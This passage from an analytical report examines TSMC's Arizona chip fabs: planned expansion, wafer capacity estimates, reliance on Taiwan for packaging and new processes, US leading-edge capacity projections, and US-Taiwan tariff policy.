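Plans for the later fabs are less certain. TrendForce's *TSMC Boosts Arizona Investment by US$100B, Plans 4 More Fabs* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report of ten fabs and two packaging plants, while EconoTimes' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Arizona Phase in $265 Billion Expansion* (2026) gives a range of six to more than ten. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said on the *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that the schedule would depend on the market. He also said that developing a new process, building the capacity and bringing it to full production now takes five to seven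 years.

TSMC says only that the Arizona site will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month. AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026) allows a rough estimate of how many wafers Apple's orders require. If each Apple chip measures 100 square millimetres and 90% of them work, 100 million chips a year require about 13,000 wafers a month. TSMC's 3 nm capacity alone is more than ten times that.

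Packaging is the most immediate gap. The first dies for Nvidia's GB300 came out of the Arizona fab in July 2026, but TSMC still had to fly them to Taiwan for packaging (Saleem, *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*, 2026). Without Taiwan, another company would have to package those dies to turn them into finished AI chips. TSMC is planning its own packaging plants in Arizona and has signed a ten-year agreement with the American company Amkor to expand packaging in the United States (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S*, 2026).

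In 2024 the Boston Consulting Group and the Semiconductor Industry Association projected that the United States would have 28% of the world's leading-edge logic capacity by 2032, up from none in 2022. Taiwan would still have 47%. The projection counts every process below 10 nm as leading-edge, though some will be old by 2032, and includes Intel's and Samsung's planned factories. It also predates most of TSMC's $265 billion plan, so the American share could be higher if TSMC builds on schedule.

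A share of that size would greatly reduce the danger. A quarter of the AI chips that non-Chinese companies make in 2026 would be about 11 million H100-equivalents, ten times China's output. But the United States would need enough packaging and memory to finish the chips, and it will remain exposed until the factories are built.

Trade policy adds to the uncertainty. Taiwan and the United States have agreed on a 15% tariff on Taiwanese goods. In July 2026, Washington announced a 10% duty on some of these goods under a different law, according to Focus Taiwan's *U.S. announces Section 301 tariffs; some Taiwan goods to face 10% duty* (2026). Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reports that Taiwan's vice premier said the rate could change depending on an American investigation into excess manufacturing capacity. In November, Taiwan's government said it expected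 the agreed 15% to hold despite new American tariff proposals, according to the Thai news site RYT9.

The trade agreement also encourages Taiwanese investment. In September the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, expected Taiwan to announce another $20 billion to $30 billion, according to Taipei Times' *Taiwan to announce at least US$20bn in US chip investments* (2026). But producing abroad is more expensive, and TSMC expects its new foreign fabs to lower its gross margin by three to four percentage points over the next several years.

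Even if they were packaged in Arizona, American AI chips would depend on memory from South Korea and on silicon and chemicals from Japan. A war that closed East Asian ports could interrupt these supplies.

Arizona also depends on Taiwan for new technology. TSMC began mass production at 2 nm in Taiwan in late 2025, almost two years before the first Arizona fab for that process is due to receive its machines. If Taiwan were lost, the American fabs could keep using the processes they already had, but TSMC would have to rebuild much of the organisation that develops new processes.
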